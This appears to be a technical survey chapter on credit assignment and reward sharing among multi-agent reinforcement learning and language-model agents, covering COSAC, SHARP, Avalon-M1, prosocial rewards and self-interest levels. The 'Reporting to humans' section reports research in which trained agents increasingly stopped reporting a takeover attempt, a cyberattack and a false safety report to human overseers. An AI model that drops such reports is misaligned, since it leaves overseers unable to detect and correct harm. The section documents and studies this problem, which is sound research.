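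Neither method can represent every game. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents get 8 if both choose their first action, 0 if both choose their second, and −12 if they choose differently. For each agent, the first action is 20 better than the second if the partner chooses its first action, but 12 worse if the partner chooses its second, so no fixed pair of scores for the two actions can be right in both cases. The best possible sum of the agents' scores is wrong by 8 for every joint action, however much data the agents collect.

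In that game, the agents still reach the best joint action by choosing their highest-scoring actions, but this fails in the climbing game from the previous section. If the agents explore at random, the best-fitting sum ranks each action by its average reward, so both agents choose C and get 5 instead of 11.

Specialised methods also turned out to be less necessary than many researchers had expected. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment on the same StarCraft tasks. PPO is a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. In a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents with a team reward and shared policy parameters learned to divide the work.

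### Idle agents in language-model teams

Developers often train language models by sampling several attempts at the same task and comparing their scores. An attempt's advantage is roughly its score minus the average score of all the attempts. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The simplest way to extend this to a team is to give every agent's words in an attempt the same advantage.

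Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one of two agents trained on a shared reward could stop contributing. They studied ReMA, a system in which one model plays two roles. A planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps, and a reasoner carries them out. They measured each message's influence by hiding the message from the model and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the planner's influence grew while the reasoner's fell almost to zero. The reasoner often just copied or summarised the planner's text, or left its turn blank.

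The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the cause to the training formula, which divides each attempt's advantage by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and an eight-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn gets half the advantage in the short one and an eighth in the long one. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter early in training, so this rule favoured them. Under the same formula, short failures are penalised more per turn than long ones, because the penalty is divided by fewer turns, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. The bias towards short conversations must therefore come from the successes.

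Their method stops dividing by the number of turns, and it rewards influential messages and helpful decisions to discard earlier work and start again. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for a single trained agent and 52.0% for ReMA. On one of the harder benchmarks, its score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when they restored the division and to 45.3% when they removed the reward for influence. The shared signal was therefore only part of the problem, and a designer who finds an idle agent should also check the training formula. A reward for influence has to be used with care too, because a wrong message can influence what follows as much as a right one.

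### Estimating each agent's contribution

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate individual credit for agents that act in a fixed order, such as a planner followed by a programmer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the team many times, and fit a model that predicts the team's reward as a sum with one number for each agent's action.
2. For each agent, let the later agents' policies generate responses to the action it took and to other actions it might have taken.
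3. Credit the agent with the difference in predicted reward.

The method needs no extra runs in the real environment because the fitted model predicts the rewards. Deshmukh and colleagues first tested it on small artificial games with known rewards. The table shows each method's regret, a measure of the reward lost during learning, so lower is better.

| Number of agents | Same credit for all | COSAC |
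|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

Sharing one signal worked better than COSAC with two agents and about as well with four. With larger teams, COSAC did better, and its lead grew with team size. A third method, which replayed the later agents' work in the real environment to measure credit, had a regret of 0.273 with ten agents. It had the same number of reward evaluations as the other methods but used a large share of them on replays, which left fewer for learning.

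Inaccurate individual credit can lead to worse results than shared credit. In another game, two agents were rewarded when their action numbers were both odd or both even, and penalised otherwise. This reward can't be written as a sum of each agent's separate contribution. COSAC's regret was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for shared credit. It fell to 0.084 only when the model included a term for each pair of actions.

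The results with language models favour COSAC, but less clearly. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, the final team reward was 0.91 with COSAC and 0.84 with shared credit. When it depended on individual correctness, shared credit did slightly better, with 0.92 to COSAC's 0.90. In a second test, a planner, programmer, reviewer and finaliser worked on ten coding tasks, and COSAC reduced the reward lost during training by 61%. One task accounted for 81% of that gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC mostly helped the team learn faster.

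SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and the workers it assigns to search for information. Every agent receives the team's result, a reward for valid tool calls and an individual credit. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked. This is a single difference reward, although the paper calls the credit Shapley-based. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

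With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best team trained without individual credit and 27.9% for a single trained agent. On one benchmark, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for only the planner, 48.0% for only the workers, and 50.8% for both.

Even after this training, removing a worker would have hurt the result in only 13% of cases and helped in 4%. In the other 83%, it would have made no difference. Some of those workers may have been useless, but others may have been like the two carriers, who each get a difference reward of zero because either can replace the other.

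How rewards are divided among agents can affect the team's performance even if the total doesn't change. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used a kitchen in the game Overcooked where a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. Both chefs always shared the reward for a delivered soup equally, but deliveries were too rare at first to learn from, so the designers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The team's average score was 65.6 when the chefs shared these smaller rewards too, and 0.4 when only the chef who performed each step received its reward.

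A second version with different rewards gave the cook the supplier's share of the credit for each ingredient placed in the pot. The score again fell to 0.4, and the number of useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Rewarding the agent that completes a step is therefore not the same as rewarding contribution. The supplier's difference reward for a soup would be large, because there would be no soup without the supplier.

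### Avalon-M1: one signal for nine agents

Zarov and colleagues tested the simplest scheme on a much larger scale. They trained one model with 120 billion parameters to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The executive decides whom to hire and for what. After each attempt, the researchers added up all the team's rewards and applied the same advantage to every word that any agent wrote. They did not estimate individual contributions, although they did directly penalise faulty tool calls.

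A time limit gives the team a reason to work in parallel. Two agents doing a job together earn more than one doing it alone only if they get further before time runs out. A penalty also applies if the executive hires fewer specialists than it is allowed.

Over 200 training steps in 147 environments, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four team sizes, including a single agent, so the rise isn't purely a gain in teamwork. After training, a team with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The team scored much higher on a set of hard mathematical proofs (39.0% compared with 23.8%) but lower on two of the three coding benchmarks. Two other models, not trained in this setup, did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

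The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work also rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists planned or offered help far more often. There are some signs of diminishing returns from adding specialists. In the long training tasks, the number of lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. The specialists weren't necessarily idle, because many tasks had a fixed amount to build and some specialists tested or reviewed code instead of writing it.

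A team of nine also uses more computation than a single agent. To allow for this, Zarov and colleagues refused a single agent's answer until the agent had produced as much text as the team. On the benchmarks where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, the longer attempts recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. They also ran eight agents that didn't communicate and had the model choose the best answer. Across 14 benchmarks, the team's average score was less than a point higher than the average for these chosen answers.

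The clearer advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that the team finished about three times as fast as the single agent with the same amount of text, and nearly twice as fast as the eight independent agents. All these comparisons use the same trained model. They didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing budget, so it isn't known whether training a team produces a better model than training one agent.

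### Whether individual credit is needed

Zarov and colleagues conclude that agents don't need individual credit to learn useful teamwork in settings like theirs. COSAC and SHARP both improved on teams trained with shared credit. These findings are compatible, because shared credit can work without being the best method available. Zarov and colleagues didn't run a version of Avalon-M1 with individual credit, so their result can't show whether that version would have learned faster or better.

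The studies also differ in how much data they used to average out the noise. COSAC used 12 attempts per update in its coding test. Avalon-M1 used 16 attempts at each task and hundreds of tasks per update. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they needed these large batches, and they don't know whether the method would work for teams of hundreds of agents.

Avalon-M1's agents also all share one set of weights, while each agent in COSAC's coding team learned its own. In the two-action example, if all n agents use the same policy, each attempt provides n examples of how that policy behaves. This offsets the extra noise from having more agents, so the number of attempts needed stays about the same as the team grows. With separate policies, that number grows in proportion to n. Individual credit would still help agents with a shared policy, but they need it less. The calculation assumes similar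 agents whose contributions add up, which is only roughly true of an executive and its specialists. Sharing weights doesn't prevent idleness, which occurred in ReMA even though its two agents shared theirs.

Some developers avoid the problem by training only one member of the team. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that delegates work, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved credit. Mixed rewards are also common. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, in a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, 15 used a mixture of reward types, 10 used a purely shared reward and 4 used purely individual rewards.

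For a small team with plenty of training data, a shared reward is a sensible place to start. Individual credit becomes more attractive when the team is larger, each attempt uses a lot of resources, or the agents learn separate policies. Either way, the designer should measure what happens when each agent is removed, and when similar agents are removed together. If two agents can each do the other's job, removing only one at a time would make both look useless.

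### Reporting to humans

A shared reward doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative in other situations. Zarov and colleagues put versions of Avalon-M1 from different stages of training into an eight-player stag hunt, which succeeded only if at least six players chose the stag. The share that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents increasingly preferred the guaranteed payoff to relying on the others, though they didn't talk more about self-interest.

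Zarov and colleagues also tested three scenarios in which agents could do something harmful or report a problem to humans. The agents almost always refused to do harm at every stage of training, but they became less willing to report in two of the scenarios:

- When agents could take control from a human committee, at least one agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at step 50. From step 100 on, this happened in at most 7% of runs.
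- When other agents were organising a cyberattack, someone told the evaluation team in 77% of runs at step 50, in at most 3% from step 150, and in none from step 186.
- When engineers were asked to sign a false safety report, the share who told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68% at step 190, and ended at 53%. The difference between step 50 and step 200 was not statistically significant.

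Until the last stage of training, the agents in the cyberattack scenario nearly always considered reporting in their reasoning, so they had noticed the problem. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This is plausible, since a report takes time and earns the team nothing before the deadline, but they haven't tested it. It is also unclear whether the shared reward contributed to the decline, because there was no comparison with an agent trained alone on the same tasks.

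If the explanation is right, individual credit wouldn't solve the problem. A difference reward measures how much an agent adds to the team's reward, so an agent that stops work to warn a human would get no credit for the warning and might lose some for the delay. The designer would have to include reporting in the reward itself, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try next.

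## Giving each agent a share of the others' rewards

A shared reward gives every agent's reward the same weight. A designer can instead give each agent a smaller share of the others' rewards, so that it gains when they do well but still gains most from its own success. Researchers call this mixture a prosocial reward, and OpenAI Five's "team spirit" was one example. A partial share may also be easier to agree on, because owners who would never pool all their agents' rewards might still exchange a fifth of them.

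### Ways of writing the mixture

For two agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, replace agent i's reward with

(1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

An agent with α = 0 is selfish. At α = 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call fully prosocial, and at α = 1 it ignores its own reward.

With n agents, each can keep a fraction s of its own reward, its self-interest share, and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

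sRᵢ + (1 − s) × (average reward of the other agents)

When s = 1/n, every agent's reward has weight 1/n, which is equivalent to a shared reward.

Another convention applies the weight to the result for the whole group. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Chen and Kempe in which each agent in effect puts a fraction β of its reward into a shared pool, which is split equally among all n agents. If the numbers are costs, β is the weight on the average social cost. Each agent gets back β/n of its own original reward, so its self-interest share is 1 − β + β/n. The same formula applies to team spirit.

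Social psychologists weight an agent's own result by cos φ and the average of the others' results by sin φ, where the angle φ is called social value orientation (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*).

| Convention | Selfish | Shared reward | Self-interest share s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight α on the partner (two agents) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 − α |
| Share s of its own reward | 1 | 1/n | s |
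| Weight β on the average of all agents | 0 | 1 | 1 − β(n − 1)/n |
| Angle φ | 0° | tan φ = n − 1 | 1/(1 + tan φ) |

A setting of 0.5 therefore has several meanings. With five agents, an agent counts its own reward four times as much as any one partner's if s = 0.5, and six times as much if β = 0.5. With two agents and α = 0.5, the two rewards count equally.

### The stag hunt

Prosocial rewards can help even when the agents agree on the best outcome, as in the stag hunt. Its general form, with foraging as the safe choice, has these payoffs:

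| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts | (h, h) | (g, c) |
| Agent 1 forages | (c, g) | (m, m) |

Peysakhovich and Lerer call the game a generalized stag hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. An agent that hunts alone then gets the lowest payoff, and joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria.

Which one learners reach depends on what they expect. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, plays its best response, and raises or lowers p after seeing what the partner did. The weight α doesn't affect its value for the two outcomes in which the agents match, because both then get the same payoff. But it values hunting alone at (1 − α)g + αc, and foraging while the partner hunts at (1 − α)c + αg. It therefore hunts when

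ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m

Solving for p gives the lowest belief at which it hunts:

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − c − g)

If h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4, a selfish agent hunts only when p is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A fully prosocial agent values each mismatched outcome at −1.5, the average of −4 and 1, so its threshold falls to 2.5/6, or about 0.42. It rates hunting alone higher than a selfish agent does because the partner still gets 1, and it rates foraging while the partner hunts lower because the partner gets −4.

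If both agents start above their thresholds, each sees the other hunt and they keep hunting. If both start below, they keep foraging. Otherwise, the result depends on how they learn. With the payoffs above, and starting beliefs drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the chances are as follows.

| | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 2.8% | 69.4% | 27.8% |
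| One fully prosocial | 9.7% | 34.7% | 55.6% |
| Both fully prosocial | 34.0% | 17.4% | 48.6% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If one agent's α is high enough, joint hunting is the only stable result, even if the other agent is selfish. A designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's own payoff, may therefore do better by making it prosocial.

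For an agent to hunt regardless of its beliefs about its partner, α must reach (m − g)/(c − g), where p* falls to zero. If foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, as in the example, this level is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward. With payoffs h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, the level is only 1/3. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against raising α above 0.5, because an agent with α = 0.8 would give up 3 points of its own reward to give its partner 1.

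### Stag hunts with learning agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained pairs of agents on the small table, with h = 2 and c = m = 1, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty was high. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

They then placed five agents on networks, where each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. The payoffs probably explain the difference. An outer agent in the star has only the centre as a partner, so once the centre hunts, the outer agent gets 2 from hunting. In the fully connected group, an agent with one hunting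 partner and three foraging ones averages −2.5 from hunting and 1 from foraging.

In the weak-link game, five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high, they coordinated poorly on the best outcome, in which everyone chooses 5.

For example, this can happen when A = 5. If the others choose at random, there is a 48% chance that all four choose at least 1, a 20% chance that they all choose at least 2, and a 6% chance that they all choose at least 3. Each unit of effort reduces an agent's own reward by 1, even if the effort is wasted. A selfish agent counts this loss in full, so its best choice is 1. An agent that weighs its own reward and the group average equally counts only 0.6 of it, so its best choice is 2. If everyone settles on 2, each gets 8, compared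 with 20 at full effort, and no agent gains by trying harder alone.

The remaining experiments used games that last many steps, with neural networks that learned from images:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, agents on a five-by-five grid collect plants worth 1 each, or catch a stag together for 5 each. The stag chases the nearest agent and hurts anyone who meets it alone.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 to both agents.
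- In Escalation, agents earn 1 each for every step they take together along a path. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the walk.
- A version of the video game Pong gives both players 1 for every hit. When one drops the ball, the other pays a penalty that grows with the number of hits.

Prosocial rewards generally improved coordination in all four games. In Harvest, making just one agent prosocial helped, because its partner could easily learn to wait for plants once the prosocial agent did. In Markov Stag Hunt, this helped little. The stag was usually chasing the agent that ran into it while exploring, and the partner was rarely there to help, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to come and help the other.

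Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend a selfish agent if the partner can't adapt enough to learn to hunt. They also note that prosocial rewards add noise when an agent has little influence on the others, and that other agents may exploit a prosocial agent in games other than stag hunts.

### How much sharing the field needs

Cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the field example with γ at 0.5, so sharing has to change the incentives there. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction s of its return and gives the rest to the other. Two agents who both restrain themselves get 4 each, and they still have 4 each after the exchange. An agent that grabs alone keeps 5s and gives its partner 5(1 − s).

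| s | Partner restrains: restrain | Partner restrains: grab | Partner grabs: restrain | Partner grabs: grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Joint restraint is an equilibrium when 5s is at most 4, so when s is at most 0.8. Below 0.8, an agent strictly prefers restraint if its partner also shows restraint. Below 0.6, it prefers restraint even if its partner grabs, so restraint is dominant, the best choice whatever the partner does.

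When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, the field is a generalized stag hunt. If an agent thinks its partner will either always restrain itself or grab at once, the formula for p* simplifies to 5s − 3. At s = 0.7, the agent therefore restrains itself only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to do the same. Giving away a fifth of each reward makes cooperation possible, and giving away slightly more than two fifths makes it safe, so full sharing (s = 0.5) is more than is needed.

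### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues' 2023 paper defines the symmetrical self-interest level s* as the largest share that agents can keep while sharing still makes cooperation dominant. For the field, s* is 0.6, the point at which an agent facing a grabber is indifferent. The measure applies to social dilemmas, in which

- the total rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others do;
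- each agent gains by defecting, at least for some choices by the others;
- everyone prefers joint cooperation to joint defection.

The first condition guarantees that s* is at least 1/n, because with a shared reward an agent gains whenever the total rises. The modified field from the discussion of shared rewards, in which both agents get 3 if both grab, violates this condition. Restraint against a grabber lowers the total from 6 to 5, and restraint becomes dominant only below s = 0.4, where each agent gives its partner's reward more weight than its own.

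The required sharing can grow quickly with the number of agents. Suppose defecting earns an agent 1, and cooperating instead gives the others 3 in total. Under equal sharing, cooperation costs the agent s and returns 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). These are equal at

s* = 3/(n + 2)

Two agents can keep 75% of their rewards, ten can keep 25%, and a hundred can keep only about 3%.

Agents can avoid much of this by directing their transfers to particular agents. If the agents are arranged in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, each agent needs to give a share of its reward only to the neighbour that helps it. A share of one quarter is enough in a ring of any size, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. If each agent's cooperation helps all the others equally, directing the transfers gives no improvement.

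For other games, Willis and colleagues find the smallest transfers with a linear program. Let tᵢⱼ be the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, including the fraction tᵢᵢ that it keeps. The program maximises a number z under these conditions:

1. Every agent keeps at least z, so tᵢᵢ ≥ z.
2. No fraction is negative, and each agent's fractions add up to 1.
3. For every agent i and every combination of the others' choices, the reward after transfers, Σⱼ tⱼᵢRⱼ, is at least as high when i cooperates as when it defects.

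The general self-interest level is the largest possible z. There are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons of the last kind, so the method suits small groups. On a laptop, it took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for 17, and each extra agent roughly tripled the time.

The program doesn't account for how the money is divided between the agents. In one example, two agents would earn 9 and 3 if both cooperated, and 3 and 1 if both defected. The solution leaves them with 6 each, which is better for both than joint defection, but the first agent may object to losing a third of its earnings. Willis and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold any transfers beyond those needed as incentives and pay them to agents that cooperated. The agents could then end up with 8 and 4.

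Equal sharing also can't assign different roles to the agents. In a three-agent game where the total reward is highest when exactly two cooperate, equal sharing can make each of the three outcomes with two cooperators an equilibrium, but the agents must still agree on who defects. Unequal transfers can make one of these outcomes dominant if the agents choose it in advance.

### Thresholds in Melting Pot

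A linear program needs the payoff for every combination of policies, which nobody can list for a complex Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the threshold by training agents. It uses three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Externality Mushrooms has five agents and several kinds of mushroom, some of which reward agents other than the eater.

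The agents first learned alone, then in a gradually growing group, each pursuing only its own reward. The researchers then lowered s in steps and trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. Starting from selfish habits makes the test demanding, because agents that abandon those habits probably have no selfish equilibrium to return to. The estimated threshold is the largest s at which the total reward, over five training runs with different random seeds, was not statistically worse than the best total at any s.

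| Self-interest share | Commons Harvest, average total | Clean Up, average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The thresholds were between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At s = 0.29, an agent's own reward counts two and a half times as much as each partner's. Sharing all rewards equally corresponds to s = 0.14, so these agents could keep about twice that share of their own rewards. In one Clean Up run, an agent learned to clean full time and picked no apples, so its reward came entirely from its share of the other agents' rewards.

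As a check, Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had only played alone. In both games, the groups trained at the threshold did best on average, ahead of those with a shared reward. This is probably because a stronger individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn what they contributed, which keeps them from idling. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting. Groups trained slightly above the threshold also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the threshold is a cautious setting for agents that may start out selfish.

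"Cooperation" here means matching the best total that these learners reached, which was well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent that had learned alone collected more than all seven together, so seven agents with a shared reward would have done better if six of them had stayed out of the way. A better learning algorithm might therefore give a different threshold.

Externality Mushrooms proved not to be a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so the eater immediately gets 0.6 less by choosing green. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and the eater later benefits when others eat the new green ones, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green. Agents trained in a full group from the start didn't learn this, while those that began alone and gained partners gradually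 did. When Willis and colleagues mixed cooperators and defectors, the total reward was highest with one defector, which doesn't fit their definition of a dilemma. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. The difficulty in this game was learning about delayed benefits, which sharing rewards doesn't solve.

### Gifts, contracts and inequality aversion

A fixed share is a single number that the agents agree on before they start, while other methods let payments or preferences depend on what happens.

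Some researchers let agents make **gifts** by adding an action that gives some of an agent's reward to another. This is flexible, but agents have to learn when to give as well as how to act, and they can choose not to give. Voluntary gifts can't sustain joint restraint in the field with γ at 0.5. Each agent can get 5 by grabbing and keeping all of its reward, so each would need at least 5 to hold back, but joint restraint produces only 8 in total.

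**Contracts.** A binding contract can make payments depend on behaviour, for example by requiring any agent that grabs to pay the other a fine of x. Grabbing alone then earns 5 − x, so joint restraint is an equilibrium when x is at least 1. If the other agent grabs, restraint earns x and grabbing earns 2, because the two fines cancel, so restraint is dominant once x exceeds 2. Fixed sharing works the same way here, since a lone grabber hands over 1 of its 5 at s = 0.8 and 2 at s = 0.6.

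To enforce the fine, someone must see who grabbed, but sharing requires only a record of rewards. Contracts over actions also become hard to write when there are many states. Sharing avoids this, but it needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to hold them to the agreement. A rational agent may also refuse to sign. In the game of chicken from earlier, a driver who expects the other to swerve can get 7 by going straight, but would get only 6 under a sharing agreement that made both swerve.

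**Inequality aversion.** An inequality-averse agent dislikes differences between its own results and other agents'. For two agents, the usual formula is

Rᵢ − a × max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − b × max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

where a is the penalty for being behind and b the penalty for being ahead. An agent that is ahead has the same reward as a prosocial agent with α = b. An agent that is behind gives its partner's reward a negative weight, so it gains from hurting the partner.

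If we apply the formula to returns in the field, a lone grabber gets 5 − 5b, so joint restraint is an equilibrium when b is at least 0.2. But an agent that restrains itself while its partner grabs gets −5a, which is never better than the 2 it would get by grabbing too. Unlike sharing, inequality aversion therefore can't make restraint dominant for any values of a and b.

In larger games, inequality aversion can still divide work more fairly. Mohamed and colleagues compared these preferences in their own versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, groups of five agents produced the most apples, about 1,530, when each agent added the others' average reward to its own. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate no apples. With one form of inequality aversion, the total was about 12% lower, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about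 a fifth of the apples.

That version used estimates of how well each agent was doing, including its likely future rewards. When agents compared only past rewards, one that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, and a strong penalty for being ahead made them stop eating altogether. In Commons Harvest, agents can also fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50, and agents penalized for being behind had a reason to use it. One group of inequality-averse agents averaged a total reward of −1,935.

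The estimates also help when an agent cannot see its partners' rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to others during training. They tested this in Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must hold a lever, at a penalty of 1 each, before those at the door can earn 10 each. Selfish learners never pulled the lever. Two versions of the method reached the highest possible total reward, 17, but the same agents took the penalty every time.

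An agent that uses its own reward function to estimate others' rewards can get them wrong. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the rest, the method still supported cooperation, but those two got no more apples than the others. Agents that saw their partners' true rewards didn't direct more apples to those two either.

### Language-model agents

Language models learn to be cooperative in ordinary conversation, but further training on their own rewards can undo this. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on three two-player games. When each agent pursued its own reward, they all became greedy.

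In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, for an average reward of 27.5. If the agent that values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. Agents trained on their own rewards scored 27.5. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards scored 49.9 when paired with each other, but greedy agents could easily exploit them.

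Piche and colleagues tested only these two extremes but, judging by the payoffs, far less sharing could be enough. When the agent that values the coins less demands them, it gains 5 and its partner loses 50. It should therefore leave them to its partner if 5s is less than 50(1 − s), which is true for any s below about 0.91. Whether a learning algorithm would respond to such a small share is an open question.

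They also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which trains an agent to favour actions that help its partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt its partner if the agent has done worse. These agents averaged 41.6 when playing with copies of themselves, less than those trained on the sum, but they gave up much less to greedy partners. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

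Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without naming the game or calling the actions "cooperate" and "defect". One version of the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and another penalized the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Such moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier, and some of the strategies it learned carried over to other small games.

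*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which each contribution benefits the whole group, and only when their difficulty suited the model. Training on games of reciprocity between pairs did not have this effect. Tennant and colleagues' results for similar small games are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in practical tasks. Reward alone is also an unreliable measure of cooperation, since *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) finds that reward can be high when cooperation is low, and low when cooperation is high.

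Some models respond to their share of a reward without extra training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could either earn 0.35 by working on its own task or give up k of reward to find information that protected another agent. The information was worth 1 to the team, and the agent received a stated share of that value, so a selfish agent should help only if its share is above 0.35 + k. At k = 0.1, for example, helping leaves the team 0.55 better off, but a selfish agent needs a share above 0.45.

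Across nine costs, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help differed from this prediction by an average of 0.013. Sol never helped when its share was just below the predicted threshold and always helped when its share was just above it. Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping reduced its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. A designer who calculated the necessary share from the payoffs alone would therefore be nearly right for Sol but would set the share far too high for Fable.

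## When partial concern for others makes outcomes worse

Giving agents a share of each other's rewards makes good outcomes easier to reach in the stag hunt and the field example, but it can make them harder to reach in other games. Agents who care about each other can get stuck in equilibria that selfish agents would leave, and an agent that cares about others can lose out to one that doesn't.

### The worst and the best equilibrium

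Two ratios measure how far equilibria fall short of the single-controller optimum. If the agents are trying to keep costs down,

- the price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total;
- the price of stability is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

For rewards, we invert the fractions and divide the highest possible total by the equilibrium total, so 1 is always the best value. The field with γ at 0.5 has one equilibrium, with a total of 4, and the highest possible total is 8, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 2. If each agent keeps between 0.6 and 0.8 of its reward, joint restraint also becomes an equilibrium. The price of stability then falls to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 2 because mutual grabbing is still an equilibrium.

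For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the worst ratio of any game in the class. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies how it changes with an altruism level a between 0 and 1. Each agent minimises its own cost plus a times the sum of the other agents' costs, so with n agents its self-interest share is 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). At a = 1, every agent minimises the total cost to all agents.

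| Kind of game | Price of anarchy | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
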